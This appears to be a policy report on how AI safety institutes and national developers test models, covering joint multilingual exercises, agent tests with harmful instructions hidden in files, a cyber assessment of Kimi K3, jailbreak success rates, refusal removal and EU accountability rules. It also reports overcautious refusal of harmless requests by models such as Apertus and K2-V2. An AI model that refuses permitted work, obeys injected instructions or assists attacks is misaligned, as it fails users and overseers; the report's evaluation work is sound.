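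In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make results comparable, and ways to bring out a model's full ability. Such guidance could have prevented much of the disagreement in 2024 if all three institutes had followed it.

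### The three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and multilingual ability | Harmful requests and cyber skills | Agents: fraud, data leaks and cyber skills |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |

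In the first exercise, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The American testers had given it worked examples only in English, so a fairer test might have produced a smaller gap.

For the second, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran them all, and native speakers at the participating institutes checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

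Another AI model also scored the answers, and its scores differed from the human reviewers' for 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. A country that relied only on the automatic scores could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one that had people check them.

Britain separately ran cyber tests on Mistral Large, including 13,000 questions from a French internal benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results of either part as a verdict on whether a model is safe to release.

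The third exercise tested agents on 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious request, ignore harmful instructions hidden in a file, or handle an ambiguous request safely, for example by asking which of two people should receive private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the better model and 23 percent for the other. Pass rates in the second exercise had reached about 99 percent in some categories, but that exercise used different models and conversational questions.

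One result in Farsi shows why the testers needed people who knew the language. On tasks about sensitive information, the weaker model passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it passed more often only because it was less able to follow malicious instructions and use tools in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

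Automatic scoring was less reliable for agents. The two scoring models disagreed with human reviewers on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the scorer and the language. In one case, they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the reviewers, so no single correction would work for every country.

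Three members (Britain, Australia and the AI Office) ran the cyber tests with various settings. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process or removing one of its tools made almost no difference. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

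Even the joint report has inconsistencies. Its results section and summary differ on which of the two models had a lower success rate when output was more random. The Canadian and French chapters give English pass rates of 57 and 60 percent for the same model. These discrepancies do not change the main findings, but institutes working separately would be even less likely to notice them.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

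Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 without the rest of the Network. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. Governments considering Kimi K3 as a fallback could therefore read an independent assessment before downloading it, though the testers had no authority to delay the release.

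The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 earned its score on the earlier stages of an attack and never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which gives an attacker full control of the target.

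Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. GLM-5.2 completed six fewer steps on average. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to break into a weakly defended network from start to finish is no longer limited to a few closed models.

These results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which leaves a wide margin of error. The network test also included only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would complete at most one of ten attempts about 15 percent of the time. Another institute could repeat the test and report three successes without either institute having made a mistake.

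The assessment also covers only cyber skills. A ministry that wants to use Kimi K3 to summarise medical records would learn nothing from it about privacy or about the model's behaviour in Greek or Korean. CAISI's tests of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included software engineering, science and mathematics, but the ministry could not learn these things from those tests either.

Other institutes could fill this gap because Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A country with a public supercomputer could test the model in its own languages and without the limits of Moonshot's hosting. Its tests would be most useful if they used the same settings as other institutes' tests.

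### What programmes have added

Japan provides the clearest example of a national programme contributing to shared testing. The second exercise tested a French model and an American one. In each language, 48 of the 699 prompts came from AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset that the institute at the centre of Japan's LLM-jp project began as an effort to make Japanese models safer. Satoshi Sekine, who works on LLM-jp's safety data, also contributed to the exercise.

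National research staff have also helped with shared testing. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. In the third exercise, France ran the full set of agent tests on a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested six open-weight models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were generally safer. It is unclear whether national AI programmes paid for any of the computers used.

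Spending on computing does not automatically give a country a larger part in testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any, although Canada has a C$2 billion computing strategy. Canada may have chosen to concentrate on translation and analysis, which it did in both later exercises.

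A country does not need a supercomputer to bring local knowledge to shared testing. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some of its material mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, which Singapore's translators replaced with Airtel Money for the Hindi version.

Kenya's tasks ran on Singapore's platform and used Singapore's scoring system, which was among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the tests or keep using the tools. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Kenya would then need some computing power of its own, or a guaranteed share of someone else's, but far less than it takes to train a national model.

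### Secrecy

The institutes have made it hard to use their results to choose a model. In the second exercise they named the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but not which scores belonged to which, so a ministry cannot use the tests to decide between them. In the third they named none. Keeping the models anonymous fits the institutes' aim of improving methods, and probably makes it easier to cooperate without embarrassing a company.

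National programmes could make governments more cautious about publishing test results, because a poor score may harm a company they have supported. South Korea's ministry gave a similar reason when it first withheld the detailed scores from its model contest. But that contest was domestic, and there is no public evidence that a government has kept a model out of a joint exercise to protect a national champion.

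Security is a better reason for secrecy. Canada's safety institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible but hold back sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways to bypass safeguards. Published questions also lose their value if developers train models on them, because a model can learn the answers without becoming safer.

Nobody can repeat a test without its questions. Institutes can partly solve this by sharing the questions privately, as France did with its internal cyber benchmark. There is no published case of security classification stopping a joint exercise, though such a case might leave no public record. The White House came close to this in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had finished.

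### Different standards

The first exercise used two testing toolkits, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. In the second, the institutes agreed on prompts and on using Inspect before they began the cyber tests, which saved time when they compared results. The third used both toolkits again, one for each subject. Institutes can therefore test together using different software, provided they agree on the settings.

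National programmes are adding tests. South Korea's model contest has its own benchmark, and Japan has JAI-Trust. A developer could eventually face a different test in every country, and might prefer to publicise its result on the easiest. No one has yet shown that a national programme has caused this.

Some differences in testing are also useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body, points out that the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. It cites a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. A single test written in English would probably miss many of them.

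A sensible compromise would be a common set of tests with identical settings, alongside local tests of each country's own design. Governments may be less willing to pay for the common tests. Stanford FSI reports that safety commitments framed around catastrophic risks have little appeal in many countries where development and jobs are more urgent. Kenya's tasks suggest one way to overcome this, because fraud is both a local concern and a cross-border problem.

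### National models are missing

Of the models named in the three exercises, Mistral Large comes closest to being a national model. The French state owns shares in Mistral, but testers could download the model's weights without the company's help, and nothing public shows that Mistral submitted it. Singapore led all three exercises and has its own SEA-LION models, but none of the reports lists one. The unnamed models in the third exercise could include a national model, but outsiders can't check.

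Timing explains part of the absence. South Korea launched its model contest only a month before the Network published the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by October 2026. Since the third exercise, the Network has concentrated on guidance, while the number of national models has grown.

The tests of Llama and Gemma 2 are still relevant to national programmes because many of the programmes' models build on those two families. But fine-tuning can change a model's safeguards, so a good result for Gemma 2 does not establish that the version of SEA-LION built on it is equally safe.

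Governments could start to close this gap without waiting for another exercise. The prompts from the second exercise are public in ten languages, and a government could require developers to run them as a condition of funding. Developers may already have trained on those prompts, so the institutes would also need to keep a new set private. France's evaluation institute recommends starting with quick tests and testing further only where these show signs of a problem, which would suit countries with few testers and several new models to check.

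## How safe are the models that national programmes produce?

Nobody outside the developer has enough evidence to say how safe most of these models are. Few developers have published tests of how much their model would help an attacker. Most published tests measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests, and users can often get round the refusals. Switzerland's Apertus has the fullest public record. Its testers found that its safeguards were weak, but that the model was not capable enough to be much use in an attack.

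### What five developers have disclosed

A safety test can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, or how much the model could help an attacker if it never refused. The second measure, capability, matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

The table covers one model from each of five countries. Results reported by a developer are vendor claims, and "unclear" means that public information is not enough to decide the point.

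| Model | Tester | Main result | Languages | Dangerous capabilities | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B (Switzerland) | Developers and three outside bodies | 29% of attacks succeeded in a standard test | English, plus four others in manual tests | Some weapons, and cyber skills; detailed scores not published | Public charter, private release criteria |
| Mistral Large (France) | Network of safety institutes | Its own score not published | Ten | Cyber skills, tested by Britain | Unclear |
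| K2-Think (UAE) | Developers | Near-perfect on 4 of 7 tests of harmful content | Mainly English | Willingness to help with cyberattacks | Unclear |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | Sarvam | Not published in the model card | Unclear | Not published in the model card | Internal specification |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | SK Telecom | 12% or 34% of attacks succeeded, depending on the mode | Korean | No separate test in the safety evaluation | Unclear |

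The French row covers Mistral Large, an older model. Mistral has since released Medium 3.5, also with open weights, according to the compliance site ConductAtlas. The results for Mistral Large are a poor guide to how Medium 3.5 behaves.

Scores in different rows are not comparable either. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, ran the same standard test on a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and 1.6 percent of attacks succeeded. When SK Telecom tried its own Korean attacks on a much larger Qwen3.5, 21.9 percent succeeded. The language, prompts and model size all differed, so we can't tell which of them caused the gap.

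In a published safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to adopt one (METR, 2025). But the safety duties behind the code apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the AI Act. By the rule of thumb used earlier, both A.X K2 (about 1.7 × 10²⁴) and the larger Apertus model (about 7 × 10²⁴) fall below it.

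### How the Swiss tested Apertus

The Apertus team ran benchmarks on each candidate for release, then tested it by hand. A single danger could block a release if it was likely and serious enough. The team also made versions with the refusals removed, to see what the model could do for someone who had disabled its safeguards.

Three outside bodies got early access, including to these altered versions. Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory, looked at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense tested cyber skills.

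Without refusals, the models wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons. Xu and colleagues report that none of the instructions contained enough information for someone to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is on the web. The researchers assumed an attacker working at home, so their own tests left out making biological and nuclear weapons. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what a trained biologist with a laboratory could get from the models.

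Orange Cyberdefense found Apertus much less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. The model also too often failed to produce output in the format that automated attack tools need.

This is better evidence than a refusal score, but outsiders can check little of it. The team keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help an attacker, and offers its review of the manual tests on request. Two of the three outside bodies have relevant expertise but belong to the Swiss state, whose public institutions also built the model, so a foreign government might want another assessment.

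### Models that refuse too much and still give way

The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 percent when testers used human-written jailbreaks. It also refused 81.5 percent of requests in a test of mostly harmless questions that sound harmful. Xu and colleagues point out that some of the test's requests should be refused, so the rate of needless refusals is lower. Even so, the model seems to respond more to suspicious wording than to the user's intent.

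The UAE's K2 models have similar problems. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model scored only 0.11 out of 1 on a test of harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, and that jailbreaks could still get past its safeguards. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that the earlier K2-Think model resisted long hostile conversations well but sometimes helped to plan cyberattacks.

Compared with K2-V2, the newer K2-Horizon refuses fewer harmless requests but is worse at resisting jailbreaks and keeping secrets. Its developers conclude in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that the two models are about equally safe overall. The trade-off matters to buyers, and a single average would hide it. A hospital whose staff ask about overdoses needs a model that refuses fewer harmless requests, while a public website needs one that is better at resisting jailbreaks.

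Refusals can also inflate neutrality scores. K2-V2 looked more neutral than K2-Horizon on controversial regional questions, partly because it declined 29.5 percent of them and the test counted each refusal as balanced. K2-Horizon declined 12 percent and gave fully neutral answers to 71 percent.

The Safety Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) is an independent measure designed to capture both kinds of failure. It combines four public tests with an adversarial test of the company's own. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a developer cannot raise a model's score simply by making it refuse more.

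### South Korea's A.X K1 and A.X K2

SK Telecom's two models show why a lack of safety evidence is not evidence of danger. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), published in January, divides the model's evaluation into seven categories, none of which is safety. A ministry that read it at the time had no reason to call the model safe or unsafe.

Seven months later, SK Telecom tested A.X K1 and its successor with 224 hostile prompts in Korean. Most built up to a harmful request over several messages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of attacks that succeeded with and without the models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

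| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

The test showed that A.X K1 had weak safeguards, but nobody could have inferred that from the lack of a safety category in January, since the test could equally have shown that the safeguards worked.

The gap between A.X K2's two modes is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 224 prompts the margins of error are only about four and six percentage points. For requests to help with malicious activity, the attack success rate rose from 15.8 percent in non-thinking mode to 52.6 percent in thinking mode. GLM-5.1, by contrast, became safer when it reasoned at length, so testers cannot assume that results in one mode predict results in the other. SK Telecom's benchmark results are mostly for thinking mode, in which A.X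 K2 is easier to attack.

These are SK Telecom's own figures. Its staff helped write the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers. A company that trains a model's safeguards and also designs the test may overlook the same attacks in both. South Korea's AI Safety Institute could repeat the test with prompts that SK Telecom has never seen.

SK Telecom also tested whether a false document would lead models to wrong answers. On 836 questions about Korean manufacturing, A.X K2 scored 69 out of 100, but only 41 when given a document that supported a wrong answer. It still did better than the other five models. Any ministry that uses such a model to summarise documents from the public would be exposed to this weakness, even if no user asked for anything dangerous.

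### What fine-tuning passes on and what it weakens

A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's factual errors, biases and security weaknesses along with its skills. Fine-tuning may correct a fault the developers know about, but it is unlikely to correct one they never tested for. K2-Think's developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, so some of its weaknesses may have come from Alibaba's training. Identifying them would require running the same tests on both models.

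Training from scratch does not remove this problem entirely. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less widely used languages, although the previous version did not. The Apertus team checked its later training data and found nothing that gave the model another company's identity. It suspects the cause is text written by other AI models, either on the web or in the published reasoning examples it used. Xu and colleagues cite research in which models picked up a "teacher" model's identity even after researchers had removed every mention of it.

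Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safeguards, either deliberately, by an attacker, or accidentally, by a ministry adapting the model. Models usually learn to refuse requests late in training, from few examples. Refusals made up 0.4 percent of Apertus 1.5's main fine-tuning data (about 16,000 of 3.7 million examples), and safety examples made up 0.9 percent of A.X K2's. Later training stages added to the safeguards in both models.

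SK Telecom found that using reinforcement learning to improve one ability on its own often accidentally made the model worse at behaviour that this stage of training did not cover. It responded by training several abilities together and adding safety examples in later stages. A small team that fine-tunes a model only on translations may not think to take these precautions.

Tests of the original Apertus do not cover Ticino's version. The risk is probably low if only officials use it to translate documents, but a similar model that answered questions from the public would need its own safety test. The original Apertus team recognised a related danger in *Apertus* (2025), where it planned to train smaller models on the larger one's output "without eroding multilingual and safety properties".

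### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can change the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the copies that people already have.

This affects most national language models. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, governments outside the United States and China were backing 50 such projects by January 2026. Of these, 37 had released their weights and another six had announced they would. Only three were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, Oman's Moein and a Vietnamese model for public administration.

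The Apertus team asks people to accept a usage policy before downloading the model, which also lets the team notify them of updates. A hospital that registers will hear about a serious fault and can install the update. But the licence lets anyone pass the model on, so the team cannot reach everybody who has it, and an attacker would ignore the notice.

A month before Apertus 1.5 was released, 15 organisations tested whether it was ready for practical use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger version could keep generating text after calling an outside tool and make up the tool's answer. A faulty setting caused this, and the developers corrected it before release. If OnPrem.ai had found the fault after release, every organisation with the model would have had to correct it itself.

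Open release has safety benefits too. Researchers can study Apertus at different points in its training to find out when an unsafe behaviour first appears. A government that depends on a closed model cannot do this unless the developer gives it unusually deep access. For a model with limited abilities, these benefits may outweigh the small risk of release. But a developer cannot recall an openly released model if it later proves more dangerous than it seemed.

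### Faults in languages that large developers neglect

The Apertus team ran its manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian both because many people in Switzerland speak it and because developers have relatively little Serbian text to train on. The model consistently warned users who asked about dangerous health advice in the other four languages, but not in Serbian. In Serbian, it was also less likely to refuse requests about weapons and tended to accept a false claim that a real person had faced a lawsuit.

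A test in English alone would have missed all of this. A foreign developer might have missed it too, because it would have had little reason to prioritise Serbian for Switzerland. Domestic testers found the fault, but the result also counts against a simple version of the case for national models, because Apertus is a domestic model meant to serve many languages and it still failed in Serbian.

In automatic tests in several languages, the toxicity rate of the larger Apertus model's answers rose from 3.7 to 7.0 percent between versions, and the smaller model's rose from 4.7 to 7.9 percent. Over the same period, both models got better at recognising toxic statements in English.

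Local developers can also cover risks that a global test would leave out. Sarvam says it trained its models on India-specific risks as well as standard ones, and used automated attacks to find difficult cases. This claim describes the training and doesn't report test results. The headings in a copy of the model card for Sarvam-105B cover mathematics, coding and agents, but not safety. Sarvam could publish its results by language, since it says the model performs well in 22 Indian languages.

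The South Korean telecoms company KT defined its own risk categories for its Mi:dm 2.0 models, including social, economic and legal harms. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), it reports that one of the models gave safe answers on these categories more often than a Meta model of similar size, though this too is a vendor's claim about its own model.

Public research money can produce tests that any developer may use. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) is a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, covering both text and images. State bodies paid for half of it, and a research centre run by KT and Korea University paid for the other half. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), an academic study of national models, also had Korean state funding. Speakers of Chinese, English, French, Thai and Norwegian helped its researchers set up tests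 in six languages.

Local tests can help even a country that decides against a national model. SK Telecom's prompts worked three times as often on GLM-5.1 as on Qwen3.5 when neither model reasoned at length. A Korean ministry choosing between the two could learn more from this difference than from either model's English scores.

### Does a weaker model need less testing?

CNAS writes that national models trained from scratch all "lag far behind the frontier". Their developers can therefore argue that these models need less testing, because they can do less harm than models anyone can already download. Repeating every frontier test on a small translation model would protect hardly anyone, and the money might do more good if it were spent on tests in Serbian.

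The argument holds up well for Apertus. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its main defence against misuse is its limited ability, not its refusals, but they knew this because they had tested the model with its refusals removed. A developer that skips this test because its model is weak is only assuming that the model could do little harm without refusals.

The argument also applies only to harms that require great skill. A model does not have to be at the frontier to give bad health advice or make false accusations, and a less capable model may do so more often. In one test, the larger Apertus model gave false answers to 59.6 percent of short factual questions, up from 54 percent for the previous version. Public services are likely to encounter these harms more often than requests for help with weapons, so a national model with a modest budget still needs thorough testing for them.

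Falling costs weaken the argument further. On the trends given earlier, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year, and a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 4.5-fold a year. A capability that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $5 million in two years and just over $1 million in three. A developer could reach a level that once worried frontier companies without increasing its budget.

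SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 15 percent fewer tokens than A.X K1, with the same number of active parameters, so A.X K2 needed less computing by the usual rule of thumb. Yet the company reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, including a rise from 1 to 45.8 percent on one set of difficult mathematics problems. These are the company's own claims about general ability, not evidence that the model can help build weapons. But they make a safety assessment of A.X K1 a poor guide to A.X K2. A threshold based on training operations would also have ranked the weaker model as the riskier one.

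Meta's Muse Spark gives some idea of when more thorough tests might become necessary. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold, which helps to explain why Meta did not release the weights. By the formula used earlier, a programme with a tenth of a frontier budget lags by about a year, so it could build a model of similar general ability in 2027 or 2028. Its government might want to publish the weights. Dangerous abilities do not always increase with general ability, so only a test would show whether the new model had them too.

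Many developers ask whether their model is worse than those already available. This comparison makes sense for weapons, since an attacker will use the best model on offer, but it works less well for ordinary harms. The Apertus team decided that their model's failure to warn about health advice in Serbian should not block its release, partly because other common open-weight models did worse. That comparison does not protect a Serbian speaker who relies on the Swiss model. If every developer reasons this way, a fault they all share will never stop a release. For ordinary harms, a funder would do better to set a fixed standard, such as a minimum rate of correct warnings in every language the public service uses.

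## Does a state hold the AI developers it supports to account?

States seldom hold the AI developers they support to account for how their models behave, mainly because few countries have binding rules on this for any developer. France and Germany argued for softer rules in 2023, after lobbying by Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, but American companies that neither government backed wanted much the same. There are too few cases to show whether regulators are more lenient with developers that their government supports. A state has more power over a domestic company than over a foreign one, but this only helps if its courts and regulators are independent enough to act.

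### One government in several roles

A government that funds a developer may also own part of it, buy from it, promote it and regulate it. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, combines several of these roles. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British public spending, lists economic growth first in its summary of DSIT's purpose. In 2024 DSIT took over the units that build digital services and AI tools for the rest of government. It also houses AISI. Narayan, the minister who answers MPs' questions about AISI's testing, told MPs in May 2026 that the £500 million for domestic AI companies would help those companies "grow and anchor in the UK" (Parallel Parliament).

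Farrell sees an advantage in having technical experts so close to political power, because ministers hear about dangers quickly. The same closeness could make it awkward for AISI to publish a bad result about a company the government has invested in, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

The political conflict of interest may be larger than the financial one. If delays from a safety test cost a company £50 million, a government with a 10 percent stake loses about £5 million, which is trivial for a treasury. A minister who has presented the company as a national rival to OpenAI has more to lose if the company publicly fails the test.

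Suppose a ministry uses a state-backed model to answer questions about disability benefits, and the model wrongly tells thousands of people that they do not qualify. The ministry and the developer might be accountable to three groups.

| Who can demand an answer | What they can do | How state support could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and regulators | Order disclosure, a correction, a fine or a suspension | The regulator may report to the ministry that funds the developer |
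| Parliament and auditors | Question ministers and check what the money bought | Ministers may withhold details as commercially sensitive |
| The people affected | Complain, appeal or claim compensation | The ministry and the developer may blame each other |

An auditor could find that the project met its budget while the claimants still had nowhere to appeal.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

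The best-documented case of governments defending their developers comes from the final talks on the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models.

Mistral was only two months old. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the company had 22 employees but soon met the head of the Commission's digital department and dined with President Macron. Cédric O, a co-founder who had called for more regulation when he was France's digital minister, led its lobbying. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. Corporate Europe Observatory does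 not show that he broke this rule, but some French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

Aleph Alpha had similar access in Germany, meeting ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models, and the German government took up this argument.

The talks broke down on 9 November. At a technical committee meeting, governments led by Germany, France and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments then set out their position in a joint paper. Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Companies could choose whether to sign, but the rules would bind those that did,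 according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the three governments argued the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This is partly right, since the same model can summarise minutes or write a fraudulent email. But a small company that builds an application on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or remove a dangerous ability. Rules that covered only applications would make that company responsible for risks that the model's developer is better able to reduce.

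Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which the Parliament was already asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, objected that under the governments' plan no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises.

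The Commission offered a compromise in which developers of the most powerful models would document them and accept official monitoring. TIME reported that negotiators discussed it on 21 November and that officials expected it to become the basis for the remaining talks. The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of negotiation.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
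|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All foundation-model developers | Those that sign a code | All general-purpose developers, with extra duties above a computing threshold |
| Main duties | Several, including checks on fundamental rights | Those in the code | Transparency for all, plus evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports above the threshold |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary to join, no sanctions at first | Binding, with fines |

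The three governments failed to keep binding rules out of the Act, but the heavier duties covered far fewer developers than the Parliament had wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 was above the threshold when the deal was made. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

### Did Mistral get special treatment?

The lighter rules applied to everyone, so they helped Mistral and also American developers, who had lobbied for them too. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet policymakers in 2023, and 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with business. State backing seems to have given Mistral more influence, since its government had a vote on the law, but Mistral's aims were common in the industry.

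Technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. This remains a suspicion, because two companies with the same interests could have acted this way without an arrangement. Mistral denied lobbying to block regulation, according to techcom.pages.dev.

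Similar lobbying followed over the code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes pressure to weaken it, particularly from American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The digital industry's total spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*.

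Mistral's position has been mixed. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European business leaders in a public letter asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. In the same month Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice. Meta, a much larger company without state backing, refused, so in this case the state-backed company accepted more oversight.

Lobbying over a law is different from enforcing it leniently. To show leniency, someone would have to find that a supported developer received a lighter penalty than another developer for a similar breach. That comparison cannot yet be made under the AI Act, because the Commission is not publicly known to have fined any developer of general-purpose AI models under it.

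South Korea has taken action against companies it supports. Its science ministry removed Naver from the national model contest for using borrowed weights. In August 2025, the ministry chose SK Telecom's consortium for the contest. That same month, the privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won (nearly $100 million) over a leak of customer data. The fine did not concern an AI model, but it shows that state support does not always protect a company from penalties. The regulator probably found it easier to impose the fine because it does not run the contest.

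### What twenty jurisdictions require

Even an independent regulator needs a rule to enforce. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and the UAE. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official law databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They accepted only original texts as evidence and used an eight-step test to decide which documents to include. AI models helped to extract and translate many of the provisions, and the researchers checked these against the originals. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

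The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. About half of the jurisdictions, including France and Germany, have none of their own, although EU law binds developers in both countries.

The study follows accountability through four steps, from predicting harm to reporting it, and finds a gap at each.

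| Step | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Assessing serious risks | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with an authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Banning dangerous uses or abilities | 56 percent of the 127 bans do not say who would notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

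Where evaluation rules exist, they often let organisations assess themselves. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent tester. Most provisions specify a type of test but not the result needed to pass. A developer could therefore comply by testing its own model, even if it found a serious weakness and told nobody.

South Korea may be an exception to the finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The study's detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. Another part of Korean law covers high-performance models, and one criterion is that training took at least 10²⁶ operations. SK Telecom's A.X K2 used about a sixtieth of that, by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, so this part of the law would not cover it.

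Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If AISI found that a British-backed model had weak safeguards, it could publish the result but could not order the developer to fix them. Britain has 12 binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

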